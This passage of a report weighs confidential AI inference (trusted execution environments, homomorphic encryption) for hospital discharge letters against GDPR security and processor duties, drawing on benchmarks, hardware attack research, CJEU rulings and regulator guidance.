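Researchers measure how much confidential inference slows a model by running it on the same hardware with the protection on and off. Chrapek and colleagues tested Llama 2 models on Intel processors and on an Nvidia H100 GPU. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on a server rented from Google Cloud. Asad and Grunseid used Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. The table shows how much throughput (tokens produced per second) fell with the protection on.

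| Study | Hardware and model | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel processors, Llama 2 | Under 10% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 GPU | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 GPU, Mistral-7B | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 GPU, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 GPU, Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200 GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, tuned software | About 1.5% |
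| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, tuned software | About 3% |

Wang and colleagues report speed losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, calculated as a percentage of the slower, confidential speed. The table uses the ordinary speed as the base, as the other studies do, so its figures are lower. Wang and colleagues also found that users waited 22% to 28% longer for the first word of a reply. They advise operators of similar servers to plan for 15% to 25% extra capacity.

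The wide range in the B200 results comes from how the processor and the GPU communicate. The GPU's arithmetic runs at nearly full speed in confidential mode, but each hand-off of work from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because the instruction crosses an encrypted channel. In one test, the software made about 185 hand-offs for each step of text generation, which added about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid reduced the penalty by bundling many hand-offs into one and by letting the GPU keep working while it sent back its results.

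Larger workloads also reduce the penalty, since the fixed delay becomes a smaller part of a longer step. *EnclaveX* (2026) found this pattern on Nvidia's H200 GPU, where the overhead was high for short prompts and small batches and fell as both grew. Encrypted traffic between GPUs adds a separate overhead, which raised the loss to about 14% for very short replies from the eight-GPU server.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and their best results needed modified software. A hospital that rents a server and uses standard software should expect results closer to the other figures in the table. Even so, the slowdown is far smaller than with HE. A 39% loss of throughput means the same work takes about 1.6 times as long, whereas Jayashankar and colleagues' encrypted run on a B200 took about 12,000 times as long as the unencrypted one.

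### What the client still has to trust

Every attestation ultimately depends on a signing key that the chip maker controls. If the maker lost control of its keys or built a faulty chip, a false report could look genuine. Singh, Cobbe and colleagues point out in *Enclaves in the Clouds* that many TEE designs are proprietary, which can make it hard for outsiders to establish how they work or test the makers' claims. They also note that one flaw in a mass-produced chip can affect a very large number of machines at once.

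The chip's firmware needs the same trust, and it changes over time. In August 2026, Intel (2026) released updates for high-severity flaws in the firmware module that runs TDX, some of which could disclose information. An attestation report is therefore useful only if the verifier also requires recent firmware, since it could otherwise approve a machine with known flaws.

Attestation also shows only which program is running. A TEE will protect an inference program even if that program sends copies of prompts to an outside log. Singh and colleagues warn that an enclave (another name for a TEE) can make matters worse by shielding faulty code from inspection. They also note that TEEs originally held small, simple programs, whereas cloud services now put whole operating systems inside them, which leaves more room for mistakes. A public log of software, like Apple's, lets researchers look for such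 problems but does not ensure that they do.

A provider can run misuse-detection filters inside the trusted execution environment, where they can read the prompt, but the client then has to know what information the filters send out when they flag something.

The verifier is the remaining weak point. A client that leaves verification to the provider trusts the provider to report failures honestly. Clients that do their own checks can face another problem. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) describes how a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at the Dresden University of Technology found that a common way of combining attestation with a TLS connection confirms what software a server runs but does not reliably confirm that the client is connected to that server. The client could check a genuine machine and send its data to a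 compromised one. The researchers tested seven methods of linking the evidence to the connection, and none fully solved the problem. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing. An internet standards group is now using formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a protocol has its claimed properties, as it writes the new standard.

### Attackers with physical access

Research in 2025 and 2026 has also shown that attackers with physical access to a server can defeat the current Intel and AMD TEEs. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail, which recovered secrets from both companies' systems on servers with modern memory. SecurityWeek reported that it also undermined Nvidia's GPU attestation, which depends on the processor's TEE.

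*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that someone who controls a server's software and has brief access to the machine can interfere with protected VMs on Intel and AMD processors. On Intel TDX, they could also forge the attestation, so a VM under the attacker's control would pass as a trusted one. An optional, stricter TDX setting prevents some of these results but not the forgery. The equipment cost less than $200.

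Intel and AMD responded to the TEE.fail attack by saying that their guarantees do not cover physical attacks of this type. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's earlier position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave this as the reason for planning no fix. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and was preparing a public statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. AMD does sometimes go further than its guarantees require. In December 2025, it released updates for a different weakness that needed physical access, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* calls them an additional layer of defence.

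AMD's guarantees also exclude some attacks that need no physical access. Researchers showed that software on the host machine could be used to infer a protected VM's activity from its patterns of memory use. AMD's *TDXRay* classed these techniques as known behaviour outside the guarantees and recommended that developers write programs that reveal less. However, *Mior* (2026) and *SKYFALL* both report that someone who controls an AMD server's software can access data in confidential VMs, and AMD has registered the SKYFALL flaw as a vulnerability.

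The exclusion of physical attacks matters a great deal in cloud computing because the provider owns the building. The possible attackers De Meulemeester and colleagues list include data-centre staff, people who handle the hardware during delivery, and authorities with legal powers to demand access. A TEE still stops an administrator working remotely and prevents most accidental copying of prompts into logs. But it protects the hospital much less from a provider that is determined to read the letter or is ordered to by a court or government.

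A provider can reduce the physical risk by controlling who enters its data centres and by keeping a record of its machines, as Apple does for the Google servers in PCC. A device or an auditor can use that record to check whether a machine is approved. Clients who rent an ordinary confidential VM usually have no such record to consult, so they rely on the provider's own account of its physical security.

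## What the GDPR requires for the security of client data

A hospital that sends discharge letters to a cloud model usually has to rely on the provider's assurances about physical security, but the GDPR still makes the hospital responsible for the letters. The provider also has security duties. Some duties arise when the two sign a contract, before the first request, and others apply while the model runs or after a leak. None of them requires that the provider be unable to read the data, but whether it can read the data affects how hard several of them are to meet.

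### The contract with the provider

Article 28 of the GDPR allows a controller to use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees" of appropriate technical and organisational measures. The hospital must therefore examine a provider's security before signing a contract. The GDPR does not define a sufficient guarantee. A provider can cite an approved code of conduct or certification, but only as part of the proof.

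The contract must require the provider to process the letters only on the hospital's documented instructions, take all the security measures that Article 32 requires, help the hospital with its own duties, and delete or return the letters when the service ends. The provider must also ensure that everyone it authorises to process the letters has a duty of confidentiality. This requirement would have little purpose if the GDPR barred the provider's employees from ever seeing client data. The GDPR allows for some of them having access and regulates what they do with the data.

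The same article covers subcontractors, such as the network company that decrypts requests to OpenAI's regional addresses. The provider needs the hospital's written authorisation to use a subcontractor and must impose the same data protection obligations on it. If the subcontractor fails to meet them, the provider remains fully liable to the hospital. If the hospital's software has already encrypted the letter for a TEE or under HE, a subcontractor that removes the outer TLS layer sees only ciphertext. A mistake by the subcontractor would then expose less, but the hospital and the provider would still need the authorisation and the contract.

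The provider must also allow audits, including inspections. Singh and colleagues note that clients of large cloud companies have limited ability to meaningfully inspect those companies' operations. They suggest that attestation could fill part of this gap and help the provider demonstrate its compliance. But attestation is much narrower than an audit, because it doesn't show how the provider vets its staff or guards its buildings.

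Singh and colleagues argue that many of the legal benefits of TEEs go to the provider. If a letter leaks in readable form, a provider that used a TEE can argue that the leak happened elsewhere, which may leave the hospital to explain it. A hospital that pays extra for a confidential service therefore also gives the provider evidence that could be used against the hospital.

The maximum fine for poor security is also lower than the figure vendors tend to quote. The Confidential Computing Consortium's white paper gives 4% of turnover, which is the GDPR's upper limit. For failures to meet the security requirements, Singh and colleagues give a limit of €10 million or 2% of global turnover, whichever is greater. A regulator can still apply the upper limit if it finds that the company also broke the general principle of integrity and confidentiality in Article 5.

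### Security appropriate to the risk

Article 32 directly requires both the hospital and the provider to ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk". In deciding what is appropriate, they must consider the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purposes of the processing, and how likely and severe any harm to people would be.

The article then lists examples of measures, starting with pseudonymisation and encryption. The words "including inter alia as appropriate" introduce the list (inter alia means "among other things"), and "as appropriate" makes encryption conditional. The hospital and the provider have to encrypt where the risk, the cost and the available technology justify it, and the GDPR does not list cases in which they always must.

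The same test applies to data in use. Article 32 includes unauthorised access to data "transmitted, stored or otherwise processed" among the risks to consider. Running a model is a form of processing, so the hospital has to assess the risk to plaintext in a server's memory as well as on a disk. A hospital that encrypts its letters in transit and at rest must still decide how to protect them while the model runs, and it may decide that strict access controls and short retention are enough.

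Under other measures on the list, the hospital and the provider need to be able to restore access to data after an incident, and they need to test their security regularly. Encryption can make restoring access harder. If the hospital lost its only copy of an HE private key, nobody could recover the results it protects.

### Whether a breach proves that security was inadequate

A cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency led the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), to explain how judges should apply Article 32. In July 2019, the Bulgarian media reported that intruders had entered the agency's computer system and that personal data from it had appeared online. The attack affected more than 6 million people, and several hundred of them sued. One, known as VB, asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone might misuse her data, or blackmail or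 kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was at fault. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the CJEU whether the breach was enough to prove that the security was at fault.

The CJEU's *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), case C-340/21, held that a data breach does not by itself prove that a controller's security was inadequate. The court reasoned that the GDPR requires controllers to manage risks, not eliminate them, and that a duty to demonstrate adequate security would make no sense if controllers had to prevent every breach.

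However, the court placed the burden of proof on the controller, so VB did not have to show what the tax agency had done wrong. It also set out a two-stage test. The judge first identifies the risks of a breach, including how likely they are and how serious the consequences would be, and then decides whether the controller's measures suited those risks, given the state of the art, the cost and the kind of processing. Controllers have some discretion, but the judge must examine how the measures worked in practice, not only what the controller intended. An expert's report does not automatically settle the matter.

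The court also ruled that a controller does not escape liability merely because outsiders carried out the attack. It has to prove that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. Fear of future misuse can count as damage (SCL, *CJEU rules that fear of a possible misuse of personal data*, 2023).

If an intruder copies 500 discharge letters from the memory of the provider's model server and some of the patients sue the hospital, the hospital has to show that the protection was adequate for health data in a server's memory. Neither the intruder's success nor the provider's security certificate is enough to decide the case. A hospital that had never considered the security of data in use would find this much harder to show, even if ordinary cloud inference had been a defensible choice.

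Regulators have fined companies under Article 32 for more basic failings. In September 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €91 million after the company stored some users' passwords in readable form on its internal systems. In March 2025, the ICO fined Advanced, a software supplier to Britain's National Health Service, £3.07 million under the UK's version of the GDPR. Attackers had entered Advanced's systems through an account that lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Advanced was a processor, so its case shows that a cloud provider can be fined in its own right.

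Neither company's offence was computing on plaintext. A company can check a password against a scrambled version at almost no cost and never needs to store the original. A language model needs the content of the letter, and keeping that content hidden during computation costs far more. This difference is relevant under Article 32, which takes implementation costs into account.

### Four ways to process the discharge letter

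The hospital could use an ordinary cloud service, a service that encrypts stored copies with keys the hospital controls, a service that runs the model in a TEE, or one that uses HE. The GDPR does not rank these options. The table applies the factors in Article 32 to each option as of late 2026.

| Option | Who could still read the letter | Extra computing | Availability | Likely assessment for health data |
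|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud, encrypted in transit and at rest | Anyone who controls the server or its logs | None | Every large provider | Defensible only with strict access controls and short retention |
| Client-held storage keys | Anyone who controls the server while the model runs | Negligible | Some providers and some kinds of stored data | Hard to justify refusing where the provider keeps copies |
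| TEE | Someone with physical access, or who exploits a flaw in the chip or software | Up to about 1.6 times as long | Rented servers and a few model services | A strong candidate, and harder to refuse as more services offer it |
| HE | Nobody at the provider | About 12,000 times as long for a small model | Research systems and narrow features | Not required for summaries |

Every row concerns the same data, a letter that links a named patient to a diagnosis. Its disclosure could lead to discrimination or a loss of medical confidentiality. The options differ in which routes to disclosure they close. A troubleshooting log that accidentally captures prompts is more common than an attack on a memory chip, so a hospital can give it more weight. Client-held keys protect the stored copies from many such accidents, but not the plaintext in memory. A TEE protects against most of the remaining accidents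 and against a remote intruder with an administrator's password.

The meaning of "state of the art" matters most for TEEs. In its 2020 guidelines on data protection by design, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, interpreted the phrase as current progress in technology available on the market. A hospital can already rent a confidential VM and run an open model in it, so TEEs meet that description. However, the commercial model the hospital wants may not be available in a TEE, and running its own takes skills that many hospitals lack. A weaker model might also write worse summaries. Article 32 allows the hospital to take these drawbacks into account, provided it can show that it weighed them.

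Germany's federal and state data protection authorities have examined the marketing claims about TEEs, and their joint body, the Datenschutzkonferenz, adopted a resolution in June 2025 (Datenschutzkonferenz press release, 2025). *Confidential Cloud Computing* (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2025) recommends the technology as one more layer of defence, which can provide valuable protection against other clients on the same hardware and against individual dishonest employees. But the authorities concluded that absolute confidentiality is impossible, and that clients should generally assume a cloud operator has ways to reach the data.

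They argue that chip makers developed the technology mainly to protect clients that share a machine from one another. An operator that wants to read the data is a much stronger attacker, because it has physical access and many ways to alter the hardware and software. Four months after the resolution, the TEE.fail attack demonstrated this kind of weakness in Intel's and AMD's systems.

The resolution also gives clients points to check. Data stays secret from the operator only if it is encrypted at all times with keys that the operator can neither learn nor use. The operator also has to prove that it could not swap a client's key for one of its own. Data may briefly appear in plaintext when it moves from storage encryption to memory encryption. The client often cannot see the attestation unless a developer has built the application to pass it on. The authorities ask clients to document their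 conclusions, and this documentation would also help a hospital meet its burden of proof in a case like VB's.

The Datenschutzkonferenz's resolution does not bind courts, but because of it a German hospital would struggle to dismiss TEEs as unproven, since its own regulators recommend them, or to argue that a TEE alone made the provider unable to read the letters.

### How falling costs change the answer

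If the hospital summarises 1,000 letters a day, and each takes two seconds of GPU time in an ordinary cloud, the day's work takes about 33 minutes on one GPU. With the largest slowdown in the published tests of TEEs, it would take about 55 minutes, and the cost of 22 more minutes of GPU time is hardly an argument against the TEE.

If HE took 12,000 times as long, the same letters would need 24 million seconds of GPU time a day, or 278 GPUs running continuously. The hospital could reject HE on cost alone. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines support this, since under them a controller does not have to spend a disproportionate amount when a cheaper measure is also effective.

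A fifteenfold speedup would reduce the number of GPUs needed to 19. The hospital would then have to consider how much more protection HE offers than a TEE. HE mainly adds protection against physical attacks, chip flaws and an operator that acts against its client. A hospital treating prominent politicians might value this more than one summarising routine knee operations, so the two could reasonably make different choices.

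After a thousandfold speedup, the work would take less than seven hours on one GPU, so cost would no longer be a serious objection. The hospital could still decline HE if no company sold it for a suitable model, or if the approximations made the summaries less accurate. It could not rely on an old decision, because Article 24 of the GDPR requires controllers to review their measures and update them where necessary.

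The same process can make today's ordinary option unacceptable. As confidential services become cheaper and more common, a hospital will find it harder to explain why it left health data readable in memory. Singh and colleagues warn that if TEEs become accepted best practice, the law could strengthen the companies that already dominate the cloud market, because they are in the best position to supply TEEs.

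### Data protection by design

Article 25 applies the same factors earlier, when the controller chooses how to process the data. The controller must build data protection into the processing at that point and keep it there afterwards. The hospital has this duty from the moment it considers a cloud model. Article 25 does not bind processors, but it affects them indirectly because the hospital may use only a provider whose measures allow the hospital to comply with the GDPR.

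The article gives pseudonymisation as an example of a measure and data minimisation as an example of a principle. Minimisation means using no more personal data than the purpose requires. A model can summarise the letter without the patient's name, address or exact date of birth. The hospital's software can replace these details with a code before it sends the letter, then restore them in the summary. This costs very little and works with any provider. A rare diagnosis and an admission date may still be enough to identify someone, but removing the other details reduces the harm from a leak, so a TEE or HE adds less benefit.

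Article 25 also requires the hospital to process, by default, only the data necessary for each purpose. This requirement covers how long the hospital stores the data and who can access it. A hospital that does not need the responses OpenAI stores by default should therefore turn that storage off. This follows more directly from Article 25 than any duty to adopt new cryptography.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, connects the article's principles with homomorphic encryption (HE). In *Encryption and Privacy III*, it recommends HE when a controller wants a technical assurance that its processor cannot access the data. It considers HE especially interesting for special categories of data, which include health records. The AEPD argues that a contract alone offers no absolute guarantee, because the law may change or someone may process the data illegally.

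The AEPD acknowledged that the method needs a lot of computing power and bandwidth, but expected these demands to ease. It warned against encrypting too much data under one key for a long time, and advised adding another layer of encryption to the connection. Its examples, such as adding up readings from household sensors or counting electronic votes, need only simple arithmetic. The recommendation therefore does not imply that a hospital should already be running a language model on encrypted letters.

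The ICO takes a similar position in the UK. Its guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies, which include HE, MPC and TEEs, describes them as ways to implement data protection by design. The ICO advises organisations to assess case by case whether one suits their purpose, and warns that these technologies do not make unlawful processing lawful. When it published the guidance in 2023, it recommended that organisations sharing large amounts of personal data, especially sensitive data, start considering them over the following five years. This gives a British hospital a reason to consider the technologies but sets no deadline for adopting them.

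The EU's AI Act was more explicit about one narrow use. As adopted in 2024, its Article 10(5) allowed developers of high-risk AI systems to use special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias, but only with state-of-the-art security and "privacy-preserving measures", for which it gave pseudonymisation as an example. *Rewriting the rules of AI*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that an amending law extended this permission and took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the legislative tracker BILL, the amendment deleted Article 10(5) and introduced a new Article 4a.

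*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, summarises the conditions in Article 4a. Developers may use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must limit its re-use by technical means, protect it with state-of-the-art security measures, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A hospital that only uses AI to summarise its letters is not correcting bias in a model, so neither version of the rule requires it to use private inference.

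### Breach notices and unreadable data

Encryption's clearest benefit under the GDPR comes after a personal data breach. This is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or destruction of personal data, or to unauthorised access or disclosure. Article 33 requires a provider that becomes aware of a breach to notify its client without undue delay. The client must then notify the data protection authority, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. If a provider first tells a hospital about a leak at 3 p.m. on Tuesday, the hospital has until 3 p.m. on Friday. It can send any missing details later.

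If the breach is likely to create a high risk for patients, Article 34 also requires the hospital to inform the patients themselves. The hospital is exempt if it had applied measures, such as encryption, that make the affected data "unintelligible" to anyone not authorized to see it. This exemption can save the hospital from sending thousands of letters and from the publicity that follows.

The exemption depends on what the intruder obtained, so the four options lead to different results:

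- An intruder who steals a disk of encrypted logs, but not the keys, has nothing readable. Any of the four options can meet this condition. Client-held keys make it easier to show, because an intruder who also took the provider's keys would still be unable to read the logs.
- An intruder who takes over the server's operating system and copies its memory gets readable letters from an ordinary cloud service, even if the hospital holds the storage keys. With a TEE or HE, the copy contains only ciphertext.
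- An intruder who uses a physical attack to open the TEE, or who finds a flaw in the inference program, can read the letters. The hospital cannot rely on the exemption merely because it had bought a confidential service. HE would still protect the letters if the hospital's private key was safe.

Encryption can also remove the duty to notify the authority, since a copy of well-encrypted data may present no real risk to anyone. The hospital must still document every breach, including those it does not report, and the provider must tell the hospital about a breach even when the risk is low. Encryption does not help a patient whose treatment suffers because an attacker destroyed the hospital's only copy of a record.

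A hospital may find it difficult to prove that an intruder obtained only ciphertext, because a TEE that prevents administrators from looking inside also leaves investigators with fewer records of what happened on the server. The hospital therefore has good reason to keep a record of successful attestations, which would help to show that the protection was switched on during the intrusion.

EU lawmakers may soon relax the breach notification rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring controllers to notify the authority only of breaches likely to create a high risk, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026). According to comments published by the law firm White & Case (2026), the longer deadline will make little difference for most companies, because first reports contain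 few details anyway.

The higher threshold would matter more, because controllers would no longer have to report many leaks of readable but fairly harmless data and would therefore gain less from encrypting it. A leak of health data would often still reach the threshold, so hospitals would still benefit from encrypting it.

EU member states agreed their position on the reform on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament cannot begin until Parliament agrees its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). No existing obligation had changed by early November (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026), so the 72-hour deadline still applies.

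### Impact assessments

Article 35 requires a controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk, particularly if it uses new technology. An assessment is compulsory for large-scale processing of special categories of data, such as health data. A hospital that wants a cloud model to summarise all its discharge letters will almost certainly need one. A clinic that tests the service on a few letters might not, although the risk to each patient would be similar.

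The assessment has to describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, evaluate the risks to people, and set out the measures that will reduce them. The hospital is responsible for the assessment, but the provider has to help by supplying information about its systems. The hospital also has to consult its data protection officer, if it has one. The assessment is a good place to compare the four options and record why the hospital chose one, and it could later serve as evidence in court.

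Private inference can lower the confidentiality risk in the assessment but add other risks. A provider that cannot read prompts may be less able to notice someone misusing the service with the hospital's stolen login. Under HE, an approximation error could put a wrong dose in a discharge summary, which could harm a patient more than a leak would. The hospital has to weigh these risks too, because Article 35 covers all risks to people's rights and freedoms, not only disclosure.

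If the assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite the planned measures, Article 36 requires the hospital to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. A TEE could lower the risk enough to make this consultation unnecessary, because it reduces the number of people who can access the letters. The hospital could also avoid the cloud provider by running a smaller model on its own computers, and the assessment of necessity has to consider that option.

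## Whether a provider that cannot read the data is still covered by the GDPR

A cloud provider's security duties under the GDPR depend on its handling personal data for its client. A provider that receives only ciphertext and has no key could argue that it holds meaningless numbers, so the GDPR does not apply to it. If that argument succeeded, the hospital could send its encrypted discharge letters without the contract that Article 28 requires, and a regulator could not fine the provider for poor security.

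The hospital would still be covered by the GDPR. It can read the letters, so they are personal data in its hands whatever it does to the copy it sends to the provider. Whether the provider is also covered is disputed. The CJEU has ruled that the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, but it has not ruled on whether a processor can rely on this, and regulators have since taken different positions.

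### Means reasonably likely to be used

The GDPR's definition of personal data covers information about "identifiable" people but doesn't specify who must be able to identify them. Recital 26, in the law's explanatory preamble, partly answers this question. Under it, the assessment must include all the means of identification that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology.

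Lawyers long disagreed about how to apply this. Under the "objective" approach, data is personal for everyone if anyone can identify the person. An encrypted discharge letter would always be personal data, because the hospital has the key. Under the "relative" approach, whether data is personal depends on who holds it and what that party can do with it.

The disagreement reached the EU's highest court, the CJEU, in *Judgment in Case C-582/14* (2016), known as *Breyer*. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued to stop the federal government's websites from storing his IP address, the number that identifies a device on the internet. His address changed with each connection, so the government could not tell from the address alone who had visited. Only Breyer's internet provider could match the address and the time to a customer.

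The CJEU held that data can be personal even if no single party has all the identifying information. But it also asked whether the website operator was reasonably likely to obtain the missing piece. It would not be if the law prohibited identification, or if identification took so much time, money and labour that the risk was insignificant in practice. German law did not let the internet provider give the user's name directly to the website operator, but after a cyberattack the operator could apparently ask the authorities to obtain it from the provider. The court therefore held that the IP address was personal data for the operator if German law did give it this route.

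The case concerned the directive that the GDPR replaced, but the definition of personal data is essentially the same. Under that definition, a company can hold personal data even if it cannot identify anyone by itself, provided it has a realistic way to do so through someone else.

### The same data for two parties

The next important case began in June 2017, when the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took charge of Banco Popular in Spain. The SRB later invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. Participants registered with their identifying details before submitting comments. The SRB labelled the comments with codes and sent some of them to the consulting firm Deloitte, but did not send the list that linked the codes to names.

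Some participants complained that the SRB had never told them that Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises EU agencies, agreed and found that Deloitte had received personal data. The EU's General Court, which ranks below the CJEU, annulled that decision in 2023. The EDPS appealed, arguing that pseudonymised data is always personal data because the information needed to identify people still exists somewhere.

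The CJEU rejected this argument in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as *EDPS v SRB*. The comments were still personal data for the SRB, which had the list, but not necessarily for Deloitte. For the comments not to be personal data for Deloitte, it must be unable to undo the protective measures while it processes the comments under its own control, and the measures must actually prevent it from identifying the people who wrote them by other means, such as comparing the comments with other information. In *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, Chiara (2025) reads the judgment as endorsing the relative approach.

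Under the ruling, however, if a company passes coded data to someone who can identify the people in it, the data is personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for the company. A company that cannot identify anyone itself therefore still cannot treat the data as anonymous if it is likely to pass the data to someone who can.

The EDPS still won the appeal, because the court judged the SRB's duty to inform participants from the SRB's point of view. The SRB could identify the participants when it collected their comments, so it had to tell them who might receive the data, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. By the same reasoning, the hospital cannot leave a cloud provider out of its privacy notice just because the provider will see only ciphertext.

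The judgment did not settle whether Deloitte's own ability to identify people mattered. The EDPS had argued that it did not, because Deloitte was not the controller and was bound to the SRB by contract. Most cloud providers are in the same position with their customers, but the court decided the appeal without examining this argument. The case then went back to the General Court, where both sides withdrew it, according to Digital Watch's *SRB GDPR case withdrawn from EU court*, so no court made a final ruling on the facts.

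### Applying the test to the discharge letter

*EDPS v SRB* concerned coded comments that Deloitte could read, not encrypted data. But an encryption key is also additional information that one party keeps from another, so the same reasoning can apply to private inference. If we assume for now that the provider's own abilities determine whether it is covered, the outcome depends on the method the hospital uses.

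If the hospital only replaces the patient's name with a code, the provider can still read the rest of the letter. The provider could easily match a letter about a 34-year-old admitted on 4 March after a lightning strike with a local news report. Because the provider could identify the patient by other means, the letter would not meet the court's condition and would be personal data for the provider.

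Homomorphic encryption gives the provider its best argument that the GDPR does not cover it. The ciphertext contains nothing the provider could match with a news report, and breaking the encryption would take disproportionate effort. To read the data, the provider would need the hospital's key, which it has no legal right to demand. In *Breyer*, by contrast, the website operator had a legal way to obtain the visitor's name.

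Even so, the provider sends the encrypted summary back to the hospital, which can decrypt it. Read literally, the rule about passing data on could then make the summary indirectly personal for the provider. The better view is probably that returning the summary reveals nothing new about the patient, because the hospital already has the letter. However, neither judgment deals with a recipient that already has the original.

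With MPC, whether the GDPR covers the two operators depends on whether they are reasonably likely to combine their shares. Two unrelated companies in different countries have a stronger case that they fall outside it than two subsidiaries of the same group.

The provider has a weaker argument with a TEE, because the letter is decrypted inside a machine in the provider's own building. De Meulemeester and colleagues carried out their physical attack with less than $200 of equipment, so the provider cannot easily claim that the attack would take disproportionate time or money. It would have to argue instead that the law forbids the attack, or that safeguards stop its own staff from carrying one out.

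All these methods leave the provider with some personal data, such as the names and login times of the doctors who use the service. The argument that the provider falls outside the GDPR can therefore apply only to the content of the letters.

### The European regulators' draft guidelines

The European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted on 7 July 2026 for public consultation, take a position on the question that the court left open. They accept that data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, but paragraph 15 makes an exception for a company that processes data on a client's behalf. Regulators should then judge the data from the client's viewpoint. If the client can identify the people concerned, the data is personal for both, and the company is a processor with all of a processor's duties.

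In one of the EDPB's examples, a retailer sends extracts from its customer records to an agency for analysis. The records are personal data for the agency because it works on the retailer's instructions and the retailer can identify the customers. In another example, a hospital sends patient records without identifying details to a research institute, which decides for itself what to study and never returns the data. The regulators would then judge from the institute's viewpoint whether the records are personal data.

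A provider that summarises letters for a hospital resembles the agency. On this reading, the strength of its encryption does not affect whether it is a processor. Even a provider using HE with a key it could never obtain would need an Article 28 contract.

The EDPB bases paragraph 15 on the purpose of the GDPR and not on a court ruling. It argues that the rules on processors exist to stop controllers from escaping the law by outsourcing their work, and that the contract and the processor's own legal duties have to operate together. Other paragraphs of the draft complicate the picture:

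- Under paragraph 9, there is no need to assess whether data is anonymous for a company that cannot access or process it, has no meaningful connection to anyone who can, and is unlikely to receive it from them. A provider might claim this exception because it cannot read the letter. But it stores and computes on the ciphertext, which is a form of processing, and its contract connects it to the hospital. The exception fits a complete outsider better.
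- Paragraph 20 covers identification with the help of others, including decryption by methods that another party controls. Such help counts only if the company is reasonably likely to obtain it. A provider using HE is not, so this paragraph would point towards anonymity if the provider's own viewpoint applied. Paragraph 15 prevents that result.
- Under paragraph 34, a contractual promise is not equivalent to a legal prohibition. A promise can support technical measures but cannot replace them, because the parties may change or ignore it. A provider of confidential inference therefore gains little from promising never to open its machines, and two MPC operators gain little from an agreement not to combine their shares.

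The draft also warns against relying on a company's lack of motive to identify people, since motives change and a company may be forced to do so. The EDPB generally assumes that people will obey the law unless there is concrete evidence of a risk that they will not. It lists rogue employees and foreign intelligence agencies among those who might try to identify someone. For a TEE, these points could make the letter personal data even from the provider's viewpoint. Paragraph 15 therefore makes the most practical difference for HE, where the provider would otherwise have a good argument that the data it holds is anonymous.

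Oddly, this means that if the hospital gave the same ciphertext to a research institute and a cloud provider, the institute might have no duties under the GDPR while the provider had many, although neither could read it. The outsourcing argument is also weaker here than usual, because the hospital keeps all its duties and the provider cannot misuse data it cannot read.

A provider that cannot read a hospital's data can still harm patients by losing or corrupting the files, or by hiring a careless subcontractor. In *EDPS v SRB*, the CJEU said that the law cannot give a company duties that require identifying people if it has no way to identify them. Most of a processor's duties do not require this. A provider can keep its servers secure and report a theft without knowing any patient's name, so it is reasonable to require both.

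### The Swedish report on Volvo's trucks

A little over three months before the EDPB adopted its draft, Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, asked whether the provider was processing the data for its client at all, rather than whether the data was anonymous for the provider. IMY's *Trusted execution environments for connected vehicles* (2026) is the result of a project with the truck maker Volvo Group, the telecoms company Ericsson and CanaryBit, which develops software for secure data processing.

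Volvo wants to analyse video from its trucks' cameras, and the video may show identifiable people on the road. The trucks lack the computing power to do this on board, so they would send encrypted video over the mobile network to a TEE hosted by a mobile network operator. Each truck would have its own TEE, which would exist only while it was needed. The service was not yet operating when IMY published its report, so the authority assessed only a design.

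Volvo would decide which software may run in the TEE and would check the attestation itself. It would also keep the encryption keys, which the system would release only after a successful check. If a check failed, the TEE would shut down and erase its contents.

IMY had no doubt that the GDPR applied to Volvo at every stage, including inside the TEE. It found little to suggest that the mobile operator was a controller, because the operator would have no say in what data Volvo processed or why. It was less clear whether the operator was a processor.

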